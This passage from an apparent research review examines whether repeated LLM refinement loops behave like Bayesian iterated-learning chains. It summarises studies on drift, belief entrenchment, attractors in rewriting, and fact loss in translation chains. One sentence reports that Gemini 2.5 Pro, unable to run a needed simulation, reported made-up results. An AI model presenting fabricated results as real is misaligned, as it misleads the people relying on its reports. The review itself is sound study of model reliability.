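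Participants in Whalen and colleagues' study got more from their predecessors than those in Beppu and Griffiths's study, who received examples they could not tell apart from data about the world. Whalen and colleagues told participants that the answer came from someone else and told them how many tests that person had seen, so they could weigh it accordingly. A refinement loop could label its earlier drafts in the same way.

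Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, measured how much of a belief each learner in a chain has to pass to the next. Their simulated learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each learner sees one outcome, updates its belief and sends it on through a channel with a limited number of bits. The researchers computed the best possible channel for each limit and followed the chains for 20 generations.

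Below about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first and never recovered. Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy often dipped, recovered and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, the chains improved almost as steadily as they would have with perfect communication. The thresholds are specific to this task, but Prystawski and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds for other settings.

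More communication was not always better, either. Chains that could pass two or three bits did worse after 20 generations than chains that could pass none. Even with no bits passed, learners in this model inherited a fairly confident belief that the three outcomes were equally likely, and it took several observations to undo it. The first generation did not start with this belief. A draft that sounds certain could similarly hinder the next call, whatever probability the model gave its answer. Learning from the more successful members of the previous generation partly made up for a poor channel.

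### When the world decides what there is to talk about

The world can also influence a chain without telling anyone the right answer. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, learners hear words for things and events, but the things themselves favour no language over another. Perfors and Navarro drop this assumption. If a language carries expectations about what exists, then seeing a set of objects x changes the probability of each language h before the learner has heard a single word. In their derivation the chain settles at approximately

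π(h) = Σ_x P(h | x) Q(x)

where Q(x) is the actual distribution of objects in the world. This has the same form as the limit for fresh data, and for the same reason: at every step the world supplies something that bears on the hypotheses. The approximation requires each learner's sample to be representative, in the sense that it leads to about the same posterior as an average sample would. A single datum in the two-hypothesis example is far from representative, since it puts the probability of h₂ at either 0.69 or 0.03, and this explains why the formula gives 0.63 there when the exact answer is 0.57.

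Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares in six sizes and six shades of grey. In one condition, the sizes fell into a small group and a large group with a gap between them. In another, the shades fell into a dark group and a light group. In a control condition, both varied evenly. The first person in each chain learned random three-letter words for the squares, and each later person learned the words the previous person had typed. Nobody received feedback. The researchers ran two chains of 20 people in each condition.

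The languages came to follow the gaps. Perfors and Navarro scored how well the final words matched a simple division by size or by shade, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. In the size condition, the languages scored 0.70 for size and 0.08 for shade. In the shade condition, they scored 0.07 for size and 0.70 for shade, and in the control condition both scores were close to zero. Two chains per condition is a small sample, as Perfors and Navarro acknowledge, but the pattern was consistent. They reach the same conclusion from a series of experiments in a later paper, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014).

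They also point out that earlier experiments could hardly have detected this effect, because every participant saw the same evenly spread objects and only people's expectations could shape the outcome. The results therefore do not contradict the evidence that chains reveal priors. For a refinement loop, the results suggest that it matters whether the source material stays in the prompt. A model that repeatedly revises a set of categories can keep them in line with the documents it is sorting if it still sees those documents, but not if it sees only its last list of categories.

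### Selection for usefulness

Chains without feedback also tend to lose distinctions. The number of different words fell sharply in all of Perfors and Navarro's chains. A language with one word for everything is the easiest to learn, and a pure transmission chain does not penalise it for being useless.

Kirby and colleagues added such a penalty in work published in 2015, which *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* summarises. Without pressure to communicate, the chains produced degenerate languages, in which many meanings share a word. When people also had to use the language to communicate, the chains produced compositional languages, which are easy to learn and still distinguish meanings. *Iterated learning and communication jointly explain efficient color naming systems* reports a related result, in which a combination of learning and communication led neural networks to colour vocabularies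 that were efficient and resembled human ones.

In these cases, selection rewards successful communication rather than truth, and two people who share a false belief can still communicate well. A loop that keeps whichever draft a reader likes best will likewise move toward what readers like, and accuracy will improve only as far as readers can recognise it.

The two-hypothesis example shows how strong selection has to be. Suppose that the question stays in view, and that whenever a round changes the answer, a check either accepts the change or restores the old answer. The long-run odds of the right answer are then

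odds = (9/4) × (rate of accepting corrections) / (rate of accepting new errors)

where 9/4 is the odds without any check, equivalent to 0.69. A check that accepts corrections twice as often as new errors raises the share of right answers to 0.82. One with the opposite tendency lowers it to 0.53. To reach 90%, the check has to accept corrections four times as often as errors. If the question drops out of view, the starting odds are only 1/4, and reaching 90% takes a ratio of 36. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) models refinement by language models in the same way, with a long-run accuracy that depends only on how often a round fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones.

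Letting people who hold the true hypothesis attract more learners, as in the previous section, is a weaker remedy than checking each answer. When the question is not in view, even unlimited selection of this kind cannot raise the share of people who hold the true hypothesis above 63%, because someone who learns from a single datum provided by a teacher who holds it still picks the wrong hypothesis 37% of the time.

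### Conditions for tracking the truth

Prystawski and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every chain of the kind they study. Suppose that the truth is one of N equally likely possibilities. The probability that the chain fails to identify it is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

Here I is the total information that learners pass to each other or the total information they have about the truth, whichever is smaller, measured in bits. The information about the truth comes from the first learner's prior and from everything that anyone in the chain observes. With 1,024 possibilities and I equal to 4 bits, for instance, the chain must fail at least half the time.

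A chain that tracks the truth therefore needs informative observations and a way to pass on what learners infer from them, and neither can replace the other. If later observations add nothing, more rounds cannot lower this floor, however well the learners communicate. As the earlier examples show, learners must also give a predecessor's output the weight it deserves and not count the same evidence twice.

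The limit depends on the information available, not on the amount of computation. The numbers in 17 × 24 determine the answer, so the floor on errors is zero from the start. Where the floor is higher, test results, search results and human labels can lower it. A critique by the same model can at best bring errors closer to the floor.

Even an ideal Bayesian learner that samples its answers can have room to improve without outside information. When h₂ is true, the question's single datum points to h₂ 90% of the time. A learner that samples gets 63% of these questions right, while one that always picks the most probable answer gets 90%. A loop could raise accuracy from 63% to 90% by selecting the answer the learner rates most probable. In the 10% of cases where the datum is misleading, the same selection would remove the few right answers that sampling had produced.

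## Whether a language model behaves like a Bayesian learner

Premise 2 is that a language model call approximates the Bayesian learners of the last two sections. This requires the model to combine the text in its prompt with its prior using Bayes' rule, and to sample its answer from the resulting posterior. If the model also writes the text for the next call, it has to interpret such texts in a way that matches how it writes them.

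### GPT-4 as half of a learner

In Zhu and Griffiths's 2024 chains, GPT-4 made the predictions and a program produced the data. The lifespan guess was one of several tasks. In the coin task, GPT-4 received the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in another hundred. The program then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate. In a causal task, GPT-4 received data on how often a gene was active in DNA fragments with and without a protein, and estimated how strongly the protein switched the gene on or off.

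Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. By their estimate, the coin chains converged after one round, the lifespan chains after two, the causal chains after seven or eight, and the chains about films' earnings after eleven. The slow convergence for films is plausible because films' earnings vary enormously, so a random amount below the total is still a clue to its size. Most lifespans are similar, so a random age is little help in predicting a lifespan. The estimate for coins is doubtful, because Zhu and Griffiths also describe the coin predictions as shifting gradually toward the extremes. In the causal task, they tested for convergence by comparing ranks. If they did the same for coins, the test could have missed this shift, since values that spread equally in both directions do not rank higher overall.

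The final distributions mostly resembled those from earlier experiments with people. For everyday quantities such as lifespans and baking times, the most common values matched. GPT-4's estimates of how long pharaohs reigned were more realistic than people's, which are too high because people have modern lifespans in mind. For coins, the predictions clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as people's had.

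Convergence alone does not show that GPT-4 is Bayesian, because any ergodic chain converges to a stationary distribution. Calling that distribution a prior requires evidence that the model also relies on it elsewhere. Zhu and Griffiths tested this in the causal task by giving GPT-4 new problems with different numbers of fragments and comparing its answers with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. When the protein could switch the gene on, predictions from the prior recovered from the chains had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. When the protein could switch the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger, at 0.27 compared with 0.26. These results are only weak evidence that GPT-4 relies on the recovered prior, and the researchers made no such comparison for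 coins or everyday quantities.

The test was also easier than a refinement loop, because the program drew the data from a known distribution and GPT-4 only had to interpret them. In a refinement loop, the model writes the next text itself and may misjudge how reliable its own drafts are, which would change where the chain ends.

### A false prior

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a chain can end at the extremes even if the model doesn't hold the strange expectation that most coins always land the same way. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it sees, so that after three heads in ten flips it predicts 30 in a hundred. The next ten flips, generated from that prediction, will contain three heads on average, but the number varies by chance. Eventually a round produces ten heads or none, the model predicts 100 or 0, and the chain stays there. Because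 the expected proportion stays the same throughout, a chain that starts with three heads in ten has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails.

This guesser behaves like a Bayesian learner who starts with a flat prior, treating every rate of heads as equally likely, and always picks the most probable hypothesis. Yet each of its chains ends at one of two extremes, a result Cui and Yu call a "false prior". They propose to detect it by varying the starting point, because chains of learners who sample a hypothesis instead of picking the most probable one end in the same distribution from any start.

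They reran the coin and lifespan tasks on six later models at temperature 1. On coins, GPT-4o mini behaved like the guesser, and its final distribution depended on the start as the calculation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku converged on a bell-shaped distribution around 50% heads wherever they started, while Llama 3.1 70B favoured low rates of heads. GPT-4o had a small tendency to avoid predicting zero heads in single answers. That left all heads as the only extreme where a chain could get stuck, and nearly every chain ended there.

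On lifespans, all six models converged to similar distributions from every starting point. GPT-4o mini therefore looked like a sampling learner on this task but not on the other, so the Bayesian description has to be checked task by task. Cui and Yu did not rerun GPT-4, so the cause of its coin result is still unknown.

### Chains in which the model writes the data

Ren and colleagues let the model do both jobs, and they worked with a different version of the theorem. Their learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, and a filter removes hypotheses that fail some task. If H_eff is the set of hypotheses that pass the filter and P₀ is the prior, their first proposition says that the chain's hypothesis approaches

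argmax P₀(h), for h in H_eff

which is the hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those that pass. The proof treats the chain as a version of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between filling in missing data and choosing the hypothesis that best fits them. Such procedures can stop at a local maximum, and the proposition allows for this.

The exception matters because the proof also assumes that each learner sees plenty of data. Under that assumption, a learner in the two-hypothesis example almost always adopts its predecessor's hypothesis, so a chain can stay at the less probable hypothesis for a very long time. Even with a single datum that is 90% reliable, learners who maximise spend half their time at the less probable hypothesis. The proposition therefore describes a tendency that some chains will not show.

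A second proposition links this to language models. Under it, a model that continues a list of examples written by a model with the same prior in effect picks the most probable hypothesis behind the list and generates new examples from it. The experiments only approximate the theory's filter, because they give the model a critique as a message instead of deleting hypotheses.

Their main experiment used a puzzle in which some objects turn on a light and others do not. The model sees a few examples and states a rule that labels each object "on", "off" or "undetermined". It then uses that rule to write new examples for the next call. To introduce a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made rules containing "screen: off" more probable. They used six prompts to create biases of different strengths.

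In one version, the rule that generated the first examples did not determine the screen's state, so the bias competed with the source. When only one object in that rule turned the light on, the probability of "screen: off" rose to nearly 1 over the generations for five of the six prompts. When four objects turned it on, the examples contained more lit lights, and the bias took hold less easily. We would expect this if a prior were competing with a likelihood, and it is the study's best evidence for a Bayesian reading. The study could not measure the prior directly, because the task requires at least one example.

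Another version tested the filter. The researchers wrote eight starting examples that fitted two rules equally well. The rules differed only in the label for the screen, and the target was the one with "screen: off". Some chains had no feedback. In others, either the model itself (self-refine) or an external program checked the model's rule against the eight examples in each generation.

| Model | Feedback | Starting examples explained, of 8 | Final rule has "screen: off" | Explains all 8 and has "screen: off" |
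|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | None | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | Self-refine | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | External checker | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | None | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | Self-refine | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | External checker | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Self-refine | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
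| Claude 3 Haiku | External checker | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | External checker | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

Without feedback, the final rules no longer explained many of the starting examples. Self-refine helped, but part of its advantage may come from showing the model the examples again in every generation. For Claude 3 Haiku, self-refine lowered the share of runs that met both criteria from 30% to 15%.

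In this version, the planted bias favored the target rule, so the prior and the truth did not conflict. If the other rule had been the target, the same bias would have pulled the chains toward the wrong answer, and the checker would have accepted that answer, since both rules explain all eight examples.

A further experiment left the hypothesis unstated. A model read 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next generation. Ren and colleagues classed an acronym as easy if it was also a common English word, and expected models to prefer these. The final share of easy acronyms was 94% when the first list had four and 44% when it had two. Passing on only hard acronyms kept the final share between 22% and 50%, depending on the first list, so selection could limit the drift toward easy acronyms. Ren and colleagues also report bias amplification in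 a model they retrained on its own outputs.

The acronym result shows a preference growing over a chain, as the theory predicts, but a theory without priors could also explain it. If a model writes easy acronyms slightly more often than they appear in its examples, and the next call imitates its output, the share of easy acronyms will rise whether or not either call follows Bayes' rule.

### What a model learns from its own answers

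A stricter test is whether a model's beliefs stay the same on average after it reads its own output, as a Bayesian learner's should. In the two-hypothesis example, the learner gives h₂ a probability of 0.69 from the question alone. If it writes a draft and reads it back, the probability rises to 0.95 when the draft points to h₂ and falls to 0.20 when the draft points to h₁. The draft points to h₂ 65% of the time, so the average is still 0.69. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. This property is why the previous section predicted flat accuracy for a loop that starts from the model's own answers.

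Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it on data whose order carries no information. If Z₁ to Zₙ are the observations so far, the condition is

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

for every k. They give the example of a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients, in which a model fills in the rest one at a time. Before it starts, it has the same information about patient 51 as about patient 100, so its average prediction for the two should be the same. If the prediction drifts as the model reads its own invented patients, it is treating them as knowledge. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

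In one study, models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families received the results of 50 coin flips and continued the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 flips. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task that described symptoms and disease in words.

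Falck and colleagues focused on short sequences because even a small chance of a lapse at each step adds up over a long one. They also suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse in the coin experiments than the largest GPT-3 model. Refinement loops rely on models trained this way.

Because coin flips and invented patients are far from ordinary use, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question many times in a row, with all earlier answers in the context. The probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised.

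The stable answers were less accurate than a single direct answer. Llama's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions was 50% with repeated answering and 78% with a direct query, and it fell by 15 and 18 percentage points on two other question sets. The prompt may have caused part of the drop, because its sample output contained a mixture of letters, which could have encouraged variety. When the researchers first added five answers from separate direct queries to the prompt, the drift shrank and accuracy returned to about that of a direct query. Kim and colleagues warn that their methods stabilise a model's answers whether or not those answers are correct.

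He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift during written reasoning. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly each step of a model's reasoning supported a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted the line

change in belief = β₁ × (earlier belief) + β₀

For a Bayesian reasoner, the slope β₁ should be zero, because nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the current belief. A positive slope means that stronger beliefs tend to rise further and weaker ones tend to rise less or fall. This pattern is called belief entrenchment.

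The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt when models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for debates about values. With a slope of 0.103, a belief of 0.9 rises by about 0.04 more per step than a belief of 0.5. Telling models to think critically had little effect on the overall average. Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the result, because when the judge rates a belief too high by chance, the next rating tends to be lower, which pushes the slope down.

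A positive slope is not always harmful, because a model that starts out too cautious could become more confident and more accurate as it works through a problem. On the forecasting questions, however, steeper slopes were associated with worse predictions. He et al. did not find this association for decisions about academic papers, where they consider the answer key noisy.

The theorem predicts that when a model reads its own answers, its mix of answers will on average stay the same. These studies suggest that the mix often shifts, either becoming less accurate or moving further in the direction the model already leaned. Premise 2 therefore fails in ways that could make a refinement loop do worse than the theorem predicts.

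### Evidence from the world, and newer models

Models come closer to Bayes' rule when the evidence is real. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often start with a biased prior about a coin but broadly update as Bayes' rule requires once they see enough flips. The remaining errors came mainly from poor priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models from five families before any instruction tuning and finds that larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem.

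Larger models still make errors. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn, and predicted the next flip after each. Smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 that the flips did not justify. The wording of the task may contribute to this overconfidence. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model that picks the most probable answer will look overconfident even if it has estimated the coin's bias correctly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a separate problem, that models' updates in multi-step games were roughly Bayesian at first and became less so as the games went on.

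The most recent of these studies suggests that written reasoning makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on worlds of fictional proteins, so that they could not rely on memory. The prompt stated the prior probabilities of eight protein classes and described how experimental results depended on the class. After each experiment, the model had to give the probability of every class.

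Without reasoning, all five models tested were far from the correct posterior. The models also chose the experiments, and by the end they gave the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal learner throughout. Its remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

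In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that a simulation was needed but had no way to run one, so it reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal learner.

These results show that recent models can carry out Bayesian inference when the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods. A prompt that asks for a better draft supplies neither, so the model would have to estimate how probable its last draft was under each possible answer. The study does not test whether models do this unprompted.

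Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If someone gives a 60% chance to an event and a 50% chance to its opposite, another person can offer them bets that guarantee they lose money. In almost every comparison, more than half of the sets of answers were open to such bets when the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

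Using the same model in every round of refinement may not guarantee the same prior. One of the errors was giving different probabilities to the same event when it was described differently. Refinement loops often start a fresh call for each round, and the draft in the prompt changes every time, so the new wording may bring out a different prior.

### Drift without Bayes

Defenders of the argument can reply that drift does not depend on Bayes' rule. If every rewrite uses the same instructions and a fresh call, the next text depends only on the current one, so the loop is a Markov chain however the model works internally. At temperatures above 0, a model gives every token some probability. If the software does not exclude unlikely tokens and the texts have a maximum length, any text can eventually follow any other, and the chain has a single stationary distribution. At temperature 0, each text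 has exactly one successor, so the loop eventually settles on one text or repeats a cycle of texts.

The reply supports the claim that the chain converges, but not that it converges to the prior. Without premise 2, the stationary distribution need not match the model's first-pass answers or any other distribution that one could measure beforehand. The reply also doesn't establish how fast the chain converges.

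People also drift for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs about the world. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, had 512 people learn how often marbles of two colours came out of a container, or how often an object had each of two names. Some people tracked one container or object and others tracked six. Tracking six and learning names each made people favour one option more consistently than the data did. Reali and Griffiths had people learn names for six objects but watch only one coin, so the contrast between names and coins may partly reflect the greater memory load.

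Griffiths and Kalish define the prior broadly enough to include the effect of memory load. But such a prior changes with the number of things a learner has to track, so it is harder to measure in one setting and apply in another. Ferdinand and colleagues used their data to predict what would happen over several generations, and they too found no one-to-one match between individual biases and the outcome of a chain.

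An alternative is to measure the endpoint directly, without assuming that the model has a prior. Perez and colleagues run chains of model calls and track properties of the texts to locate an attractor. They find that the texts at the end of a chain often differ significantly from those after a single call. This approach avoids the objections to premise 2, but finding the endpoint requires running the chain, whereas a prior would predict it in advance if the premise held.

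## What repeated rewriting does to a text

Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 model calls in which each call received only an instruction and the previous call's text. One starting text was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to somebody who had mocked his service. It opened by saying that the two were not friends and quoted the insults word for word. GPT-3.5 ran a chain from this message under each of three instructions. When told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, the model ended with a short, cool note breaking off a friendship. When told to take inspiration from the text, it ended with a paragraph about the value of genuine connections. When told to continue the text, it ended with a eulogy for a dead friend.

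Repeated rewriting can have three effects that are easy to confuse. The text can settle, so that further rounds barely change it. Its style can drift, as when the veteran's anger faded. It can also lose facts, as when the rephrased note dropped the quotations and described the end of a friendship, although according to the original there was no friendship. Each effect can occur without the others, so a text may settle without losing any facts, or keep losing them and never settle.

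The theorem about Bayesian learners predicts that chains will end in the same distribution wherever they start. Evidence for this prediction therefore has to show both that texts settle and that they end up alike even when they started far apart.

### The position and strength of an attractor

Perez and colleagues used six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, a mixture of scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They ran five chains for each combination at temperature 0.8. Software scored every text on toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. For each property, the researchers then fitted a straight line across the chains:

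final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 1, differences between the starting texts remain after all 50 calls, and if s is 0, the starting value has no influence on the final one. The researchers define the attractor's strength as 1 − s. Its position is I/(1 − s), the value that the equation leaves unchanged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that positivity runs from −1 to 1, with I at 0.3 and s at 0.4. The attractor's position is then 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 reaches −0.02 after 50 calls, and another 50 would bring it to 0.29. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 after 50 calls. In both cases, the first 50 calls remove 60% of the distance to 0.5. If the pull were equally strong at every call, each call would remove less than 2% of the remaining distance, which would be hard to notice in a single output.

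The instruction made a large difference to attraction, which was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". The gap in strength between "continue" and "rephrase" was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. This fits the theory of iterated learning, because a paraphrase has to keep most of the previous text, while a continuation need not repeat any of it. In another experiment, with Llama 3 8B, the researchers varied only how much the model was allowed to change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom led to stronger attraction for every property except length.

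Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and nearly all texts quickly reached a toxicity close to zero. Length had the weakest estimated attractors, although it was not clearly different from positivity and difficulty. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B.

Comparing models after a single call can be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one call, but after nine calls Llama's were much less toxic.

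The fitted line had a slope below 1, indicating convergence, for every combination of model, instruction and property. Random errors in scoring the starting texts would also push the slope below 1, which weakens this evidence. The equation also gives only a single end position, which may describe few actual texts when scores split into groups, as positivity scores did with both Llama 3 models. The differences between instructions are more informative, and they persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

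Each of these attractors also concerns only one property. A eulogy and a weather report can both have zero toxicity, so a strong attractor for toxicity does not show that the texts became similar in any other way.

### Texts that stop changing

Wu and colleagues measured how much whole texts changed as GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference over ten rounds. The size of each edit was the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old version into the new one, divided by the length of the longer version. They counted an abstract as settled when two edits in a row were each smaller than 2% and each changed the word count by less than 3%.

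By this standard, all 50 abstracts settled at both temperature 0 and the default temperature. At temperature 0, every abstract also had at least one round with no changes, and the first such round came after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts had such a round, and the first came after 4.7 rounds on average.

GPT-5.5 sometimes changed an abstract again after leaving it unchanged for a round. In the tenth round, it still altered 44% of the abstracts at the default temperature and 8% at temperature 0. The 8% is surprising, because a deterministic process that leaves a text unchanged once should do so every time. Temperature 0 evidently did not remove all the randomness.

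The average edit at the default temperature closely followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t is 0 for the first edit. On this curve, the first edit changes 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%. Later edits approach a floor of 0.7%, which the researchers attribute to small changes in punctuation and phrasing.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that judged the content of ten abstracts intact, also compared the quality of their versions and preferred the tenth revision to both the original and the first revision every time. The sample is small, and the scores are suspiciously neat, with every tenth revision receiving full marks for clarity, conciseness and scientific style. The average style score rose by 0.6 points with the first revision and by another 0.9 over the next nine, although the first revision usually made the largest edit. The judge may have been ranking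 the three versions against each other more than scoring each on its merits.

The prompt also made settling likely. It told GPT-5.5 to preserve all the technical content, to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. An abstract may stop changing simply because the model followed these instructions.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models for a new paraphrase in every round, so the models could not leave the text unchanged. Over 15 rounds, the texts tended to alternate between two forms. In a sentence about the filibuster, for example, "safeguard" in the seventh round became "protection" in the eighth and "safeguard" again in the ninth.

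The researchers measured this two-step pattern by subtracting from 1 the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Scores for English sentences ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. Polishing, the task closest to refinement, also scored 0.86 on longer passages.

A two-step cycle makes sense because any text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. The two-step cycle persisted when they switched at random among four prompts or raised the temperature. However, their procedure may have encouraged repetition, because by default it generated ten candidates each round and passed on the most probable one.

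### A shared destination or a nearby stop

Settling would support the theorem's conclusion only if texts with different starting points settled in the same place. If a model copies its input exactly, every text settles at once, but none moves toward any other, and the attractor strength is zero.

Small language models come close to this in some examples from *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 7B repeatedly rephrased the sentence "We begin with a prologue" and only alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. Each model settled on its own wordings within two rounds, and the sentence was still about a prologue.

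The paper gives a formal reason why the starting text can have a permanent effect. A chain may contain several recurrent classes, which are sets of texts it can never leave once it enters them. At temperature 0, every fixed text and every cycle is such a set. The previous section's argument for a single stationary distribution at higher temperatures required every token to remain possible. In practice, software often samples only from the most probable tokens, as it did in these experiments and in those of Perez and colleagues. There may then be several recurrent classes, and the starting text determines which of them a chain can reach.

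Wu and colleagues interpret their result as movement toward a region of text that the model prefers, but they did not measure whether different abstracts ended closer together. Their curve suggests that the abstracts stayed near their starting points. The ten average edits add up to about 17% of the text, so an average abstract could not have moved much further than that from its original. Wang and colleagues report that a single direct paraphrase typically changes about 68% of a text. The abstracts may have converged in style, but they cannot have converged in content.

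To test for a pull toward what GPT-5.5 writes on a first pass, Wu and colleagues could have had it write abstracts from the titles alone, then measured whether each revision moved closer to those abstracts, but they did not. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that models share a preference, since paraphrases written by several other models became steadily easier for Llama 3 8B to predict. But they measured how predictable each version was given the previous one, which can increase simply because successive versions become more alike.

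### Pictures that end up alike

Loops that alternate between captions and pictures give much stronger evidence that different starting points lead to similar outputs. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a caption and another describe the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next caption. They chose 100 starting captions to be as different from each other as possible and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, for 700 runs in total.

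One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and finally to a luxurious red room. Runs from unrelated captions ended with the same kinds of image, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues sorted the endings into 12 groups. The evidence for convergence is how closely the pictures within a group resemble each other after such different beginnings. The number of groups is not strong evidence, because the clustering method would divide any set of captions into groups.

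This resembles the theorem's prediction in that the chains end in a spread of outcomes instead of one. Some longer runs also jumped from one motif to another, as a chain should once it has reached its stationary distribution. But the researchers did not test whether the starting caption affects how likely each motif is. They also suspect, but did not test, that the motifs reflect stock photography and tourist images in the training data, which would make the motifs a prior in the loose sense.

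These loops probably drift so much further than revised abstracts because fifty words cannot preserve most of what is in a picture, so the image model has to fill in the rest each time. The instructions also called for "vivid, artistic" descriptions, which could favour storms and cathedrals. In a comparison of four captioning models and four image generators, the choice of captioning model explained about 14% of the variation in how far the captions moved per round, and the choice of image generator 0.2%.

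*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) measured how fast a similar loop stabilises. From the second round on, the similarity between successive pictures was generally above 0.75, where 1 means identical. This shows that each run settles, but it isn't evidence that different runs settle on similar pictures.

### Which facts survive

Some loops lose facts because the task requires it. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT summarise stories three times in a row, with permission to omit information. They used stories from earlier experiments with people to see which details would survive.

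The model kept the same kinds of detail that people had kept. In a set of statements about consumer products, warnings of possible harm survived about 52 percentage points more often than other statements. The advantage was 32 points for social information over other details in a story, 12 for negative events over positive ones, and 6 for details that fitted gender stereotypes over those that did not. Some facts also changed. One story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, which could mean he was helping or robbing her, and the summaries mostly made such ambiguous events negative.

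Most of the change happened in the first summary, so repetition was not the main cause. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that one summary is enough to reveal the bias. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, the "take inspiration" and "continue" tasks led to more positive texts than "rephrase", so there is no general drift toward bad news. A model that shortens a story selects from its existing details, whereas one that writes a new text can add cheerful ones. The model's apparent prior can therefore change with the task.

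Facts disappear even when the prompt asks the model to preserve all of the original meaning. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used such a prompt to translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Another model then split each result into claims and checked them against the original. In one example, which was translated through Thai, the original text was about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. In the tenth round's version, a bus received a $50,000 fine because a rock fell off it. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

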